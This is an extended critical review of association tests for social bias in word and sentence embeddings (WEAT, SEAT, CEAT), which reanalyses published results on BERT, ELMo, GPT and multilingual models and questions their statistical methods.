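Templates are slightly better at noun reduction in all six cases, but on the combined score, templates and natural sentences each do better in three. This doesn't support Xiao and Li's conclusion that templates are better throughout. The two sources seem to work about equally well.

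### When the sentence names a woman

A contextual model could in principle use the rest of the sentence to correct for a misleading word form. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) tested this in Dutch. They trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 books and used 60 pairs of gendered words to find a direction that separates male from female words. They created 5,148 sentences such as *De vrouw is een loodgieter* ("The woman is a plumber") and checked whether the vector for the job fell on the side that matched the person's gender.

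It did so in 82.5% of sentences that matched the actual majority in the profession and in 43.7% of those that did not. For a woman in a mostly male profession, the figure rose from 9% with the unmarked job title to 83% with a female ending, as in *directrice*. The ending influenced the result far more than the subject of the sentence did.

Percentages calculated from the published accuracies show that changing the subject from a man to a woman made almost no difference to how often the vector fell on the male side. With unmarked titles for mostly male jobs, it did so in 93% of sentences about men and 91% of sentences about women. For mostly female jobs, the figure was 40% for both.

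Klein and colleagues scored the jobs without the constant that forms part of the boundary between male and female words, so a score of zero isn't exactly on the boundary. This may have shifted all the results towards one side. The shift could explain part of the male default, but it hardly explains why the subject has so little effect. The model was also small, trained on about 26 million words, and larger models may use the sentence better.

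Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their gender direction mixes word endings with stereotypes. Zhou and colleagues' method can't separate the two in Dutch because it needs masculine and feminine inanimate nouns, which Dutch doesn't systematically distinguish. Klein and colleagues suggest inventing pairs of job titles, such as *blorateur* and *bloratrice*, that differ in gender but have no stereotype.

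### Including both forms

XWEAT's rule of entering both gendered forms of a word is much simpler than any of these corrections. It works for the same reason as the paired job titles, but the masculine and feminine shifts cancel exactly only if they are equally large. Zhou and colleagues found that feminine job titles lie further to the female side than masculine ones lie to the male side, probably because people also use the masculine form for men and women in general. A list with both forms may therefore lean slightly female even if the jobs have no stereotype. This lean largely cancels when both target lists contain such pairs, but not when one list contains people and the other things. The two forms also lie far apart, which increases the spread of the scores and lowers *d*.

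For Tests 7 and 8, the rule has almost no effect on the target words, because *ciencia* ("science") has no masculine form. Choosing target words of the same gender would work better, because grammar would then shift every target word by about the same amount, which affects neither the difference between the lists nor the spread. In German, for example, *Musik*, *Malerei* ("painting") and *Oper* could replace *Tanz* ("dance"), *Roman* ("novel") and *Drama*, which would make all the arts words feminine, like the mathematics words. The result might still depend on the gender chosen, since McCurdy and Serbetçi found a career effect in German among feminine nouns and none among masculine ones.

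## Testing sentences made from templates

Contextual models such as BERT are built to process sentences, so a single word is an unusual input. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) therefore put the WEAT words into short English sentences and compared the sentences' vectors. They called this the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT).

### From words to sentences

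A program first inserts every target and attribute word into a set of templates. The name Adam gives "This is Adam.", "Here is Adam.", "Adam is a person." and five more sentences. The noun "caress" gives 14, including "It is a caress." and "Caresses are things." May and colleagues call these templates "semantically bleached", because they are meant to add as little meaning as possible to the word. The encoder then turns each sentence into one vector, and the WEAT formulas run on these vectors without any change. "This is Adam." gets its average cosine with all the pleasant sentences minus its average cosine with all the unpleasant ones. (Adjectives fit only a few templates, so a noun like "caress" can count for more in an attribute list than an adjective like "happy".)

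Most encoders produce a vector for every word, so they need a rule for reducing these to one vector per sentence. The table shows each encoder's rule and how many of the 14 tests in the main article were significant at the 1% level.

| Encoder | Sentence vector | Dimensions | Significant | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe | Average of the word vectors | 300 | 12 | 7 |
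| InferSent | Highest value in each dimension across the words | 4,096 | 11 | 6 |
| GenSen | Vector at the last word | 4,096 | 11 | 8 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | Direct output of the model | 512 | 5 | 3 |
| ELMo | Average over the words, summed over the layers | 1,024 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT | Top-layer vector of the last word | 768 | 2 | 1 |
| BERT (large) | Top-layer vector of a marker placed before the sentence | 1,024 | 2 | 1 |

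InferSent and GenSen are older networks trained on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. ELMo, GPT and BERT are language models.

The last column uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which guards against false positives when there are many tests. It sorts all *n* p-values from lowest to highest. The lowest must not exceed 0.01/*n*, the second lowest 0.01/(*n* − 1), and so on. Once a p-value exceeds its threshold, that result and all those after it count as non-significant. May and colleagues applied the correction across every model and test they ran, including the many that appear only in their supplement.

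Here are the effect sizes for the sentence versions, with bold for those that survive the correction.

| Test | GloVe | InferSent | GenSen | Universal | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flowers, insects) | **1.56** | **1.65** | **1.22** | **1.38** | **0.42** | **0.81** | **0.62** |
| 3 (European, African American names) | **0.52** | **1.07** | **0.97** | 0.32 | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
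| 6 (names, career and family) | **1.74** | **1.69** | **1.63** | **0.83** | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Angry black woman | **0.62** | **0.98** | **1.05** | −0.19 | 0.52 | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Competent, plain template | **0.79** | 0.57 | **0.83** | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Competent, engineer | 0.84 | 1.42 | 1.03 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.17 |
| Likable, plain template | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.32 | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.35 |
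| Likable, engineer | 0.51 | 1.33 | 0.05 | 0.48 | −0.90 | −0.87 | 0.99 |

The three language models score much lower for bias than the older encoders, but they also show no significant preference for flowers over insects on the single words of Test 1, where ELMo scores −0.03, GPT 0.20 and BERT 0.22. It is hard to believe that BERT was trained on billions of words without picking up that people prefer flowers to insects. More likely, cosines between these vectors are a poor measure of what the model has learned. If so, the low scores on race and gender are weak evidence that the models are less biased.

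### Eight copies of every name

May and colleagues observe that sentence tests tend to give smaller but more statistically significant effects than word tests. The number of templates explains much of the difference in significance. Test 6 has eight names per list, which allow 12,870 regroupings. Using the same names in eight sentences each gives 64 sentences per list and more than 10³⁷ regroupings.

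Suppose the template made no difference, so that all eight sentences about Adam had the same vector. The effect size would stay almost the same, but its standard deviation under random regrouping would fall from 0.52 to 0.18. The p-value for a *d* of 0.45 would then fall from about 0.19 to about 0.006.

The GloVe column shows this. An averaged sentence vector contains no information about Adam beyond what is in the name's GloVe vector, so a template can only dilute that information. Yet in the angry black woman test, the result fails the correction for single words and passes it for sentences, even though *d* falls from 1.10 to 0.62. A sounder permutation test would keep all sentences about one name together and reshuffle the names.

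The correction for multiple testing makes the problem worse. May and colleagues calculate the p-value exactly when there are up to 100,000 regroupings, so with eight names per list it cannot be lower than 1/12,870, or about 0.00008. Their supplement describes 14 versions of the models and some 45 tests, which makes over 600 results. With that many, a p-value of 0.00008 passes the correction only if about 500 other results have lower p-values, so a test with eight items per list had practically no chance of passing. GloVe's effect size of 1.81 on the single names of Test 6 is close to the maximum but fails the correction, while ELMo's 0.42 on the sentences of Test 1 passes.

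(The supplement also clears up two details of the original WEAT. According to their replication data, Caliskan and colleagues used the sample standard deviation. They also fitted a normal curve to 100,000 random regroupings, which is how they could report p-values as low as 10⁻⁸.)

### The angry black woman and the double bind

Sentences make it possible to test stereotypes that are hard to express in single words. May and colleagues added tests for two of them.

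The first is the stereotype of Black women as loud, angry and imposing. The test compares 15 first names typical of white American women with 15 typical of Black American women. The attributes are 18 adjectives, such as "shrill" and "domineering", that the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins used in discussing the stereotype, and 18 opposites. The first author chose the opposites with the help of an online thesaurus, and some of them, such as "servile" and "submissive", are also unflattering. All the older encoders except the Universal Sentence Encoder show the stereotype clearly.

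The second comes from an experiment by Heilman and colleagues (2004) on women in jobs considered male. People saw women who had clearly succeeded as less likable than equally successful men. When success was ambiguous, they saw the women as less competent. May and colleagues represent clear success with sentences like "Lisa is an engineer with superior technical skills." and compare them with "The engineer is likable." and its opposites. For ambiguous success they use "Lisa is an engineer." and words for competence. The same names and adjectives in plain templates serve as a control, because a double bind should depend on the job. (Other versions describe an assistant vice president at an aircraft company in several sentences.)

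After correction, the only significant results were on the control test for competence, with GloVe and GenSen. May and colleagues conclude that the encoders associate women with incompetence "independent of context". The results don't support the contrast with the engineer versions, which use a single template and so have only eight sentences per list. With so few sentences, these tests could hardly have passed the correction, whatever the encoder had learned. Several of their effects are larger than those of the control. InferSent's effect on competence, for example, is 0.57 in the control and 1.42 in the engineer version, and its effect on likability is 0.37 in the control and 1.33 in the engineer version.

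This isn't good evidence for a double bind either. On likability, the engineer sentences raise the score in InferSent and BERT but lower it in GenSen, ELMo and GPT. With only eight sentences per list, even large changes in *d* could be due to chance. The sentences within each test also differ only in the name, so the differences in cosine may be tiny, and *d* can still be large because it is divided by their spread.

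### Suspicious patterns

May and colleagues doubted their own test because it gave "suspicious patterns of sensitivity". Tests 7 and 8, which compare mathematics and science with the arts, should give similar results. They do for GloVe, but for three other encoders the p-values of the sentence versions differ widely.

| Encoder | Test 7 (mathematics) | Test 8 (science) |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
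| BERT | 10⁻⁵ | 0.14 |
| GenSen | 0.12 | 10⁻³ |
| GPT | 0.89 | 10⁻⁴ |

The same two tests gave contradictory results in Turkish and Arabic, where poor translation of the gender words was an obvious possible cause. Here the tests use the original English words, so poor translation can't be the only reason they disagree.

The other pattern is that the p-values for ELMo's sentences fall across the racial tests, from 1 on Test 3 to 0.97 on Test 4 and 10⁻⁴ on Test 5. May and colleagues expected them to rise, because each test has shorter lists than the one before. That expectation holds only for an effect in the stereotyped direction, since longer lists push the one-sided p-value of a reversed effect towards 1.

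The effect sizes are more worrying than the p-values. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, repeated the tests and report effect sizes of −0.38, −0.23 and 0.49 for ELMo's sentences on Tests 3, 4 and 5. Tests 4 and 5 use the same names and differ only in their pleasant and unpleasant words. Replacing 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words with eight of each was therefore enough to change the measured bias from favoring African American names to favoring European American ones. This means the two lists of pleasant words don't represent the same thing in ELMo's vectors.

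To explain the odd results, May and colleagues suggest that either the templates carry more meaning than they seem to or cosine similarity is the wrong measure for these encoders. The second explanation fits better because odd results also occur without templates. On single words, ELMo's p-values for the three racial tests are 0.95, 0.45 and 0.08.

They conclude that SEAT "can detect presence of bias, but not its absence", and that nobody should use the number of significant results or the average effect size as an absolute measure of bias. They add that even a positive result may not hold for other words and sentences. This warning gets less attention, but the ELMo result shows that it matters just as much.

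### The word's own vector

Tan and Celis kept the templates but used the vector for a single word instead of the vector for the whole sentence. In "This is Adam," for example, they used the top-layer vector for "Adam". The other words in the sentence still affect this vector, but less directly. If a model split the word into pieces, they used the vector of the first piece. They applied this method to ELMo, GPT, two sizes of BERT and two sizes of GPT-2, and added tests that combine race and gender.

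For 93 combinations of test and model, at least one of the two vectors gave a significant result at the 1% level. Both vectors did in 35 of these, only the word vector in 34, and only the sentence vector in 24. Tan and Celis did not correct for multiple tests, but chance alone should produce only about four such results, so false positives can't explain most of the disagreement, though the template copies inflate significance here too. Tan and Celis recommend using both vectors. The table compares the effect sizes for the smaller BERT and for GPT.

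| Test | BERT base, sentence | BERT base, word | GPT, sentence | GPT, word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (racial names, pleasant words) | 0.95 | −0.25 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| 6 (names, career and family) | −0.74 | 0.67 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| 7 (mathematics, arts) | −0.10 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 8 (science, arts) | 0.11 | 1.02 | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| Male, female names and occupations | 0.30 | 0.98 | 1.74 | 0.10 |

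On these five tests, BERT base has a strong racial effect only with sentence vectors and strong gender effects only with word vectors. Other tests don't follow this pattern. For example, BERT base scores 0.91 with word vectors on a test of racial names and words for competence. The two kinds of vector may give different results partly because BERT's sentence vector belongs to a marker that the model learned to use for judging whether one sentence follows another. That task doesn't require the marker to summarise the meaning of a sentence such as "This is Adam."

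The word's own vector has a different weakness in GPT and GPT-2, which read from left to right. The vector for "Adam" at the start of a sentence can't reflect anything that comes later, so it is the same in "Adam is here.", "Adam is there." and "Adam is a person." Using only the first piece of a split word is even riskier. If GPT-2 split both "Latisha" and "Latonya" after "La", the two names would have the same vector in every template. Rare names are the most likely to be split, so this affects the racial tests most.

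The last row of the table also undermines one of the paper's conclusions. Tan and Celis counted how often male and female pronouns occur with stereotyped occupations in each model's training text. GPT was trained on novels, where such combinations were rarest, and it had the lowest positive score on the occupation test. They take this as evidence that bias passes from the text to the model. But with sentence vectors, GPT has the highest score of the contextual models.

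They also note that no reversed effect was significant. This follows from using a one-sided permutation test, so it is not evidence about the models. GPT's effect size of −1.57 on one of the likability tests would be significant in a test of the opposite direction.

Their tests of combined race and gender are more informative. For BERT base with sentence vectors, the names of European American men are closer to pleasant words than those of African American women, with an effect size of 1.48. The effect size falls to 0.94 when both groups are men and to 0.14 when both are European American. Most of the models' significant results follow this order, so race seems to matter more than gender in these vectors, at least for pleasantness.

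The same test on the same model can produce different scores. For the Test 3 sentences in the large version of BERT, May and colleagues report a score of 0.05, while Tan and Celis report 1.04. Both used the vector of the marker, and their GloVe and ELMo scores for this test are identical. The likely cause is a difference in the software or in how it prepared the text. The gap of 0.99 between these two English results is larger than most of the differences between languages that researchers have tried to explain by culture.

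### How researchers use SEAT now

SEAT is still in regular use. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls it "an improvement upon WEAT". It is mainly used to check whether a debiasing method has worked, and the warning that SEAT can't show the absence of bias applies most directly to this use.

*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports that a new method lowers BERT's score from 0.621 to 0.183 for gender and from 0.716 to 0.237 for race, and notes that values closer to zero "indicate lower bias". But a model whose vectors had become useless for telling these words apart would also score near zero. ELMo scored −0.03 on flowers and insects without any debiasing.

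*From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025), a study of debiasing in Maltese and multilingual models, reports an experiment in which multilingual BERT's SEAT score fell while its score on CrowS, a test based on pairs of sentences, rose. The study concludes that implicit bias went down and explicit bias went up, but a simpler interpretation is that the two tests give inconsistent results.

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) points out that non-significant SEAT results can't prove that an earlier debiasing method reduced bias. After its own debiasing, four of six tests were not significant. It concludes from this that SEAT is ineffective for BERT, but the result is equally compatible with successful debiasing.

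De Lange, Decorte and Van Hautte (2025), in *Unified Work Embeddings*, come closest to following the warning. Their model matches job titles with skills, so they tested whether it associates occupations with gender. They ran a version of Test 6 that uses words like "sons" and "girls" instead of names, and built a second test from real job titles in engineering and the arts. The table compares their model with MPNet, the general model they started from. All four effects are significant at the 1% level.

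| Test | MPNet | Work model |
|---|---|---|
| Male and female terms, career and family | 0.388 | 0.392 |
| Male and female terms, engineering and arts jobs | 1.160 | 1.570 |

De Lange and colleagues say a non-significant result would be a failure to detect bias "rather than evidence of its absence". They also say the test doesn't measure effects on hiring, and recommend separate checks before anyone uses the model for hiring. Their main conclusion, that training on job data did not remove the stereotypes, depends only on the positive results.

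The increase from 1.160 to 1.570, or from about 1.4 to 2.5 in ordinary Cohen's *d*, is harder to interpret. The work model compares texts piece by piece instead of by the cosine of two sentence vectors, but this explains little of the increase, since a variant with ordinary sentence vectors still scored 1.508. The extra training may have strengthened the stereotype. It may also have made the vectors for sentences about men, or those for sentences about women, more like one another, which would raise *d* even if the difference between the two groups did not grow.

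Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, argue that SEAT scores are not comparable even between a model and a further-trained version of it. Extra training changes the geometry of the vectors, so the score can change even if the association doesn't. They tested versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, averaging the final-layer vectors of all the words in a sentence. Their alternative describes each sentence by its cosine similarity to each of 1,000 fixed "anchor" sentences and measures distances between these descriptions.

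The argument is partly right. If training only rotated the whole space, no cosine would change, and neither would SEAT. If it crowded all the vectors together, cosines would change, but so would the descriptions, which also consist of cosines. Their version of SEAT also omits the division by the spread, which would offset some of the crowding. The new measure separated models with increased bias from the others better than SEAT did on two of three benchmarks, so it may be an improvement in practice even if the reason is unclear.

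Templates can also add information about grammatical gender in languages other than English. "This is a" barely changes from one English noun to the next, but the German article depends on the noun's gender, as in *Das ist ein Roman* ("novel") and *Das ist eine Oper* ("opera"). A sentence vector that includes the article will therefore carry more information about grammatical gender than a vector for the noun alone.

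*Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) put gender-associated adjectives and verbs into templates like "This is" followed by the word. The study used one encoder for both languages and found effect sizes of 0.93 in Hindi and 0.94 in English, which it called large by the scale for Cohen's *d*. Such close agreement across languages is rare, but the two scores may have different sources. Many Hindi adjectives and verbs change their endings with gender, so part of the Hindi score could come from grammar rather than from stereotypes, as in English. The study also chose the attribute words for their association with men or women, so a strong effect in both languages is unsurprising.

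The artificial wording of the templates can also be a drawback of SEAT in English. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), an audit of job-matching models, rejected SEAT because its sentences are short and synthetic. The audit used real biographies instead because they resemble the text that such models process, but it paired them with StereoSet, a benchmark that also uses short templates.

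## Pooling results over natural sentences

A template like "This is Adam." covers very few of the contexts in which a name appears. *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases* (Guo and Caliskan, 2020) therefore uses sentences that people wrote for other purposes. Its Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) calculates thousands of WEAT effect sizes from these sentences and pools them into one.

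### One sentence per word

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect sentences that contain the test words. Guo and Caliskan took theirs from 500 million Reddit comments posted in 2014.
2. Run each sentence through the model and keep the vector of the test word.
3. For every word in the four lists, pick one of its vectors at random.
4. Calculate the WEAT effect size from the chosen vectors.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 10,000 times and pool the results.

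Even with only two sentences per word, four lists of five words give 2²⁰ combinations of sentences, or more than a million. If a word has fewer than 10,000 sentences, some of them must be used more than once.

For the pooling, Guo and Caliskan borrow the random-effects model from meta-analysis, the statistical combination of separate studies. It assumes that the true effect differs from study to study. Each draw of sentences counts as one study, with effect size *d*ᵢ. Its within-draw variance is the squared standard deviation of the target words' association scores, and *W*ᵢ is the inverse of that:

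$$V_i=\left(\operatorname{std\text{-}dev}_{w\in X\cup Y}s_w\right)^2,\qquad W_i=\frac{1}{V_i}$$

The between-draw variance depends on *Q*, which measures how much the *N* effect sizes disagree:

$$Q=\sum W_i d_i^2-\frac{\left(\sum W_i d_i\right)^2}{\sum W_i},\qquad c=\sum W_i-\frac{\sum W_i^2}{\sum W_i},\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{between}}=\max\left(0,\frac{Q-(N-1)}{c}\right)$$

The combined effect size (CES) is a weighted average of the draws:

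$$v_i=\frac{1}{V_i+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}},\qquad \text{CES}=\frac{\sum v_i d_i}{\sum v_i}$$

Its standard error (SE) and two-sided p-value are

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum v_i}},\qquad p=2\left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{|\text{CES}|}{\text{SE}}\right)\right]$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Here is an example with three draws:

| Draw | *d* | *V* | *W* | Final weight *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
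| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 100 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 100 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 25 | 10.8 |

*Q* is 9 and *c* is 133.3, so the between-draw variance is (9 − 2)/133.3, or 0.0525. The combined effect size is 0.64, slightly above the plain average of 0.60 because draw 3 has less weight. The standard error is 0.153, and p is about 0.00003.

The first formula defines *V* incorrectly. In a meta-analysis, *V* should be the uncertainty of the effect size, but here it is the variance of differences between cosines, which is on a different scale. Halving every cosine in the example would leave all three effect sizes unchanged but lower the combined result from 0.64 to 0.61. The error probably has little effect in practice, because the variation between draws is much larger than *V* and makes the weights nearly equal.

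### Results for four English models

Guo and Caliskan ran the ten original tests and four new ones on ELMo, BERT, GPT and GPT-2. They ran each test twice, once with separate random sentences for each model and once with the same fixed sentences for all four models. The table gives the combined effect sizes as random / fixed.

| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flowers, insects) | 1.40 / 1.35 | 0.97 / 0.64 | 1.04 / 1.01 | 0.14 / 0.21 |
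| 2 (instruments, weapons) | 1.56 / 1.59 | 0.94 / 0.54 | 1.12 / 1.09 | −0.27 / −0.21 |
| 3 (racial names, pleasant words) | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.31 | −0.11 / −0.10 | −0.19 / 0.09 |
| 6 (names, career and family) | 1.27 / 1.31 | 0.92 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.11 | 0.36 / 0.34 |
| 7 (mathematics, arts) | 0.64 / 0.71 | 0.41 / 0.20 | 0.24 / 0.23 | −0.01 / −0.14 |
| 8 (science, arts) | 0.33 / 0.51 | −0.07 / 0.17 | 0.26 / 0.35 | −0.16 / −0.05 |
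| 10 (young, old people's names) | 0.11 / 0.24 | −0.01 / 0.07 | 0.07 / 0.04 | −0.16 / −0.14 |

Over all 14 tests with random sentences, the average effect size is 0.88 for ELMo, 0.54 for BERT, 0.22 for GPT and −0.04 for GPT-2. Guo and Caliskan conclude that ELMo is the most biased of the four and GPT-2 the least. GPT-2's effect sizes vary the most from one draw of sentences to another, and ELMo's vary the least.

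The paper also reports that random and fixed sentences give similar scores, but BERT's score on Test 6 is 0.92 with one kind and 0.41 with the other.

### What a significant result means

With random sentences, all 56 results are significant at the 5% level, most with p below 10⁻³⁰. These include a score of 0.01 for GPT on Test 4 and a score of −0.27 for GPT-2 on Test 2. Taken literally, the GPT-2 result is overwhelming evidence that the model's embeddings associate weapons more strongly than musical instruments with pleasant words.

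The reason is the number of draws. If *V* is the same in every draw and smaller than the variance of the effect sizes, the formulas above reduce to

$$\text{SE}=\frac{S}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where *S* is the ordinary standard deviation of the *N* effect sizes. A hundred times as many draws make the standard error ten times smaller, and the analyst can have as many draws as the computer has time for.

This happens in the published figures. On one of the new tests, GPT-2 scores 0.05 with p = 0.06 when *N* is 1,000, which implies a standard error of about 0.03 and a standard deviation between single draws of 0.8 to 1.0. With 10,000 draws, the score is 0.02 but p is below 0.01. If the effect sizes are roughly normally distributed, a mean of 0.02 with that spread means that about 51% of draws are positive and 49% negative, which is hardly a bias in any useful sense.

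The standard error measures how precisely the draws estimate the average over contexts for these particular words in this corpus. It does not include uncertainty from the choice of words. Each study in a meta-analysis has new participants, but the words that take their place in CEAT are the same in all 10,000 draws.

Statisticians have a standard correction for reused items. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect language models' judgments, applies it to 8,387 observations of 63 items and finds that they are worth only about 870 independent ones. The effective number is

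$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where *m* is the number of observations per item and ρ is the share of the variance that comes from the items. In CEAT every draw uses every word, so *m* equals *N*, and the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. With the ρ of 0.066 from *AMEL*, 10,000 draws would count as 15. The standard error for GPT-2 would then be over 0.2 instead of under 0.01. The right ρ for CEAT is unknown, because Guo and Caliskan never varied the word lists.

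*Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026), which analyses 64,380 runs of software agents, avoids p-values because any nonzero association is significant in a sample that large. It reports effect sizes and how often the direction of an effect changes. This way of reporting would also suit CEAT. Instead, the 10,000 draws have become a software default, which *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) used to judge a debiasing method.

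### A replication

Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, reran CEAT with Reddit comments from the same year and added two newer models, OPT and the multilingual BLOOM. The table compares the original scores for fixed sentences with theirs (original / rerun). The test in the last column uses the names of African American women and European American men, with stereotypes of each group as attributes.

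| Model | Test 1 (flowers, insects) | Test 3 (racial names) | Test 6 (career, family) | Race and gender combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 1.35 / 1.32 | 0.47 / 0.46 | 1.31 / 1.43 | 1.25 / 1.03 |
| BERT | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.31 / 0.20 | 0.41 / 0.35 | 0.98 / 0.54 |
| GPT-2 | 0.21 / 0.10 | 0.09 / 0.25 | 0.34 / 0.03 | −0.19 / 0.48 |
| OPT | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| BLOOM | 0.08 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

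Husse and Spitz call the differences marginal, apart from the changes of sign in GPT-2. That description is fair for ELMo, but GPT-2's score on Test 6 fell from 0.34 to 0.03 with the same words. Such a gap would be practically impossible if the standard error were really about 0.01.

Husse and Spitz attribute the change of sign in the last column to the handling of compound words. They kept such words whole, while Guo and Caliskan had shortened "fried-chicken", one of the stereotypes of African American women, to "chicken". Changing a few attribute words was apparently enough to reverse the result.

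They also found a programming error in the original SEAT code, which Tan and Celis had reused. The code retrieved ELMo's character-level vectors instead of its vectors for words in context. With the error fixed, ELMo's score for template sentences rises from 0.42 to 1.18 on Test 1 and from −0.38 to 1.38 on Test 6. Much of ELMo's strange behaviour on templates therefore came from this bug and is weak evidence about cosine similarity or the templates.

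### Can the models be ranked?

GPT-2's low scores are weaker evidence of low bias because it also doesn't score high on flowers and instruments, where a preference is expected. Guo and Caliskan suggest that negative scores arise because some words occur more often in contexts that contradict the stereotype. But with the same fixed sentences, ELMo scores 1.59 on Test 2 and GPT-2 scores −0.21, so the sentences alone can't explain GPT-2's negative score.

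The comparison also mixes different kinds of vector. Guo and Caliskan sum the vectors from all layers for ELMo but use only the top layer for the other three models. In WEATHub, Mukherjee and colleagues found that averaging all hidden layers was the most sensitive of their methods for contextual models. (A sum and an average give the same cosines.) This choice may be much of the reason ELMo ranked first. GPT-2's vectors also point in an unusually narrow range of directions, which distorts cosines.

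The four models also differ in their training text. ELMo was trained on a collection of a billion words, BERT on books and Wikipedia, GPT on books alone, and GPT-2 on web pages. Ranking the models therefore can't separate the effect of training text from the effect of model design.

Guo and Caliskan attribute the ranking to how strongly each model adapts a word's vector to its context. They argue that the more a word's vectors vary, the weaker the general stereotype becomes. A simpler mechanism would give the same pattern. Like grammatical gender, random variation from the context increases the spread that *d* divides by, so *d* falls even if the average association stays the same. Averaging each word's vectors over many sentences before calculating *d* would remove most of this variation.

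Four models are too few to establish such a relationship, and it disappeared when Husse and Spitz added OPT and BLOOM. CEAT scores don't support ranking different models, but they may be usable for comparing two versions of one model on the same sentences, provided the extra training hasn't changed how much the model's vectors vary.

### Stereotypes about race and gender together

The four new tests concern intersectional bias, or bias against people who belong to more than one group, such as African American women. Guo and Caliskan first looked for attribute words in GloVe vectors. Their detection method flags a word if it is closer to one group's names than to the other groups' names by more than a threshold. A second version keeps only "emergent" stereotypes by removing words also associated with the group's race or gender alone.

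They checked both methods on 98 words, most of them stereotypes that people had listed in a 2013 study by Ghavami and Peplau.

| Words to find | Accuracy | "Random" accuracy in the paper | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American women, all | 81.6% | 14.3% | 85.7% |
| Mexican American women, all | 82.7% | 13.3% | 86.7% |
| African American women, emergent | 84.7% | 9.2% | 90.8% |
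| Mexican American women, emergent | 65.3% | 6.1% | 93.9% |

The "random" figures are the share of the 98 words that belong to each group. Accuracy also counts words correctly left out, so a program that never flagged anything would beat the method in every row. The method may still find many of the right words, since Guo and Caliskan set the threshold to balance hits against false alarms. But they set it on the same words they used for the evaluation, and the accuracy figures are not evidence that the method works.

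The CEAT tests use the stereotypes from the 2013 study. With random sentences, ELMo's scores range from 1.24 to 1.51 and BERT's from 0.67 to 0.86, compared with at most 0.49 on the three racial tests. Guo and Caliskan conclude that people who belong to more than one minority group face the strongest bias. The choice of attributes favours that result, because they are stereotypes of the two groups being compared, while the racial tests use general words like "sunrise" and "vomit".

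Their supplementary results allow a fairer comparison because they use the same pleasant and unpleasant words for every pair of groups. In ELMo, European American men's names are closer to pleasant words than African American men's (0.57), but less close than the names of African American women (−0.35) or Mexican American women (−0.82). The largest gap is between African American men and Mexican American women (−1.15), with the women's names closer to pleasant words. At least for pleasantness, the disadvantages of race and gender are not simply additive on this measure.

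### CEAT in Bengali

Researchers have used CEAT mostly in English, but Sadhu and colleagues (2024) applied it to Bengali (Bangla) in *An Empirical Study on the Characteristics of Bias upon Context Length Variation*. They translated some of the WEAT words and replaced others with local flowers and common regional names. They then ran CEAT with passages of 9, 25, 75 and more than 75 words, using 5,000 draws each.

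Two of their four models are the generator and discriminator of BanglaBERT, which was trained on Bengali text. The generator fills gaps in a sentence, and the discriminator is trained to detect which words the generator has replaced. The other two models are MuRIL and the multilingual XLM-R. The table gives scores for the shortest passages (9 words) and the longest (more than 75 words), with an asterisk for results that are not significant at p < 0.005.

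| Test | Generator | Discriminator | MuRIL | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | 1.23 / 1.21 | 0.55 / 0.46 | 1.19 / 1.21 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
| Instruments, weapons | −0.23 / −0.26 | −0.26 / −0.17 | 0.48 / 0.38 | 0.57 / 0.77 |
| Male, female names and career, family | 0.64 / 0.73 | 0.03 / 0.02* | 0.02 / −0.09 | −0.21 / −0.29 |
| Mathematics, arts and gender terms | 0.26 / 0.12 | 0.02* / 0.06 | 0.42 / 0.41 | −0.10 / −0.13 |
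| Mathematics, arts and gendered names | −0.64 / −0.64 | 0.25 / 0.27 | −0.16 / −0.28 | −1.26 / −1.19 |

Sadhu and colleagues emphasise that scores depend on context length, but they call the differences "not drastic". Scores on any test differ by at most about 0.22 between the shortest and longest passages. Most of the change occurs between 9 and 25 words, and they recommend using about 20 words.

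The choice of model matters far more. The two halves of BanglaBERT were trained on the same text, yet one links men's names with careers with an effect size of 0.73 and the other with 0.02, so Bengali writers' views about men and careers can't explain the difference. The generator and MuRIL also associate mathematics with men when the attributes are words like "man" and "woman", but with women when the attributes are names.

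The Bengali results also confirm that significance depends on the number of draws. For the discriminator, 23 of 72 results were not significant with 1,000 draws, compared with 8 with 5,000 draws, although the scores hardly changed.

Sadhu and colleagues compared CEAT with WEAT and with SEAT, whose English templates they translated. The WEAT column uses word2vec vectors, SEAT uses BanglaBERT, and CEAT uses the generator with 9-word passages. Here an asterisk marks results that *are* significant at the 5% level.

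| Test | WEAT | SEAT | CEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | 1.77* | 0.89* | 1.23* |
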